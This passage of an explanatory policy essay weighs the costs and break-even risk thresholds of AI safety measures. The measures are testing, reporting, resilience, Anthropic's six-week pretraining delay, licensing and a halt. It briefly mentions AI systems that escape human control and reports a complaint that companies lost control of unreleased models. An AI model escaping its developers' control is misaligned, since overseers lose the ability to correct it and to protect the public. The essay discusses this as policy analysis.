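| Approval before release | $500 billion | 10% | 5% | 25% | 4% |
| Halt to frontier development | $10 trillion | 50% | 20% | Impossible | 83% |

On these figures, both groups should support testing and resilience. The training delay would roughly break even on the superforecasters' estimates, only the experts would support approval before release, and neither group would support a halt. If the loss were ten times as large, every threshold would be a tenth as high, and even the halt would be worth its cost at 2%. The assumed effects of the measures matter just as much, and people who study these measures disagree more about their effects than about their costs.

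### Testing, reporting and resilience

Testing and incident reporting have the widest support. In September 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding government safety standards and mandatory, independent audits. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed mandatory risk assessments and testing, along with outside evaluators with nearly the same access as employees. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, backed all three proposals for the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, although the group disagrees with Amodei about much else.

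How much this reduces the danger depends on whether anyone checks the companies' reports. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, holds companies to their own published commitments, but ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance. The authorities have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and their own suspicions.

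The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would require transparency reports, incident reports and independent verification. The maximum penalty in the July 2026 version is $1 million per violation per day, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). At that rate, a violation that lasted a year would cost $365 million, or about 0.6% of what Anthropic was earning annually in September. A company might pay that rather than delay an important model.

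Opponents mainly dispute how much harm regulation would do. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the concern that burdensome requirements could slow innovation or weaken American competitiveness. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the federal government, worried about overregulation, actively opposed state attempts to regulate the most advanced AI. The government has since changed its position, and by early December 2026 a White House body called the SI Force had given developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors.

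Reporting also produces evidence for other decisions, a benefit the formula leaves out. For this reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that governments set up reporting by the leading developers. If better evidence made officials two percentage points less likely to waste $500 billion on an unnecessary approval system, the expected saving would be $10 billion, which equals the whole assumed cost of testing and reporting.

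Societal resilience means making disasters less damaging whatever their cause, for example by repairing software flaws faster, watching for new diseases and keeping backups for power and payment systems. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan want more of it, and Altman said on a podcast that developers may have to slow down so that society has time "to harden" against new AI abilities. Much of the spending would be worthwhile even if AI proved harmless, because the same measures protect against ordinary crime and natural epidemics. If these other benefits covered half of the $100 billion, the threshold would fall from 1% to 0.5%.

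The dispute is about which dangers resilience can reduce. Suppose half the risk comes from people misusing AI and half from systems that escape human control. If resilience removes a fifth of the first half and none of the second, *e* is 10%, as the table assumes. Someone who thinks almost all the risk comes from loss of control would put *e* much lower. Lifland takes that kind of view, arguing that making the risk very small will require many years of slower development.

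### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (StanislavKrym 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, LessWrong forum post). The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend, and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

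The delay probably costs in the low billions of dollars. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year in September, or $7.5 billion every six weeks. If the new model would have raised sales by a quarter, a six-week delay postpones about $1.9 billion of revenue. Investors did not seem alarmed. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading that day, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

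The delay may also achieve very little. Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. If a full year's delay would remove a fifth of the danger, two and a half days would remove about 0.14%, close to the 0.1% in the table. But the forecast measures only the time gained, and the benefit could be much larger if the extra weeks of security work stopped someone from stealing the model.

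Amodei also proposed a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) calculates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. It uses the AI Futures Project's model, so its results are not independent of Lifland's. In this model, the waiting period has a larger effect than the training delay because it applies to every new model and slows the use of AI to improve AI. The resulting delay is still far shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei had said could greatly reduce the risk.

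The mathematical statistician Olle Häggström thinks even the longer wait would not be enough. He had compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) changed the 50 to 85 and repeated that the driver should stop.

One company's delay is also less effective than a delay by all of them. Suppose each of five companies would lose $2 billion by slowing down, and each slowdown would reduce every company's expected losses by $1 billion. A company that slows down alone loses $1 billion overall, but if all five slow down, each gains $3 billion. This is the prisoner's dilemma in the Axios headline. *Pacing the Frontier (2026)*, a statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, describes the same pressure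 and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing down together. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) after earlier pauses that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly endorsed Amodei's September proposal within a day, according to *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'* (Parekh, 2026). Two days earlier, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips they all use, had publicly opposed slowing down.

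### Approval before release

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe it in *The strongest AI bills yet* as a full licensing system, in which nobody could release an advanced model without approval. Independent organisations would test the models. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law.

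That practice gives some idea of the cost. In June 2026, by Parekh's account, the government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to trusted partners while officials assessed it, before the public launch on 9 July. Anthropic's entire revenue, at $65 billion a year, comes to $3.6 billion over twenty days. Several such delays a year at several companies, plus customers' losses from waiting, could approach the table's annual $50 billion. If approval took days instead of weeks, the cost and the threshold would both be much lower.

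Requiring approval to release a model would not prevent harm that the model causes while its developer is still testing it or using it for research. ARI and its allies complained in their letter that companies had not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models. A rival proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would have government evaluators test models before companies used them internally. But most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage, which would be July 2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027.

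Amodei and Lifland want the government to be able to block dangerous models. Amodei would require a clear legal process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland doubts any process can avoid disputed judgements while the science of risk assessment is so immature, but still prefers giving the government this power to trusting companies to judge their own products.

Licensing also changes which mistakes officials fear. Unlike the chairman of the uranium committee in 1940, an official who licenses AI would mainly fear approving something that later did harm, and would seldom be blamed if a medicine arrived a year late. Such an official might demand more caution than the threshold justifies. Large companies can withstand a slow approval process more easily than small ones, so licensing could concentrate the industry further. Congress could repeal the law, but the agency and the companies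 it had licensed would both have reasons to defend it.

### A halt to frontier development

Proposals for a halt differ in how long it would last. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled in September 2026 would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research until development could continue safely. People could keep using today's safe applications in the meantime. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate with China. If the talks failed, Lifland would resume as slowly as possible without falling behind.

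Lives are a better measure than money of what each side thinks is at stake. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would otherwise soon prevent one in ten of those deaths, a one-year halt would result in 6 million more deaths, while extinction would kill about 8 billion people.

| Effect of a one-year halt on the danger | Threshold if it costs 6 million lives | Threshold if it costs 30 million lives |
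|---|---|---|
| Removes 20% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Removes 5% | 1.5% | 7.5% |
| Removes 1% | 7.5% | 37.5% |
| Increases it | Never worth it | Never worth it |

The right-hand column is closer to Amodei's hopes for medicine. Even there, someone who accepted the AI experts' 3% chance of extinction should support the halt if it removed 20% of the danger but oppose it if it removed only 5%.

The main dispute is therefore about what a halt would achieve. Amodei calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. If a halt removed 30% of the danger from American laboratories but added 35% by handing the lead to less careful ones, *e* would be −5%, and no probability of disaster could justify the halt. Lifland answers that America's lead over China is far shorter than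 the many years needed to make superintelligence safe, so keeping that lead cannot solve the problem without an agreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

Whether an agreement would work depends on verification. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that Anthropic has suggested a global mechanism to slow or pause development, loosely modelled on treaties limiting nuclear missiles. The company said all the leading laboratories would have to take part, with a credible way to show they had slowed down. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine he did not think the proposal was a genuine call to slow down. Scher and colleagues make verification central to their plan because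 they assume the two governments will not trust each other. If only honest countries obeyed a halt, they would give up the medicine and much of the danger would remain.
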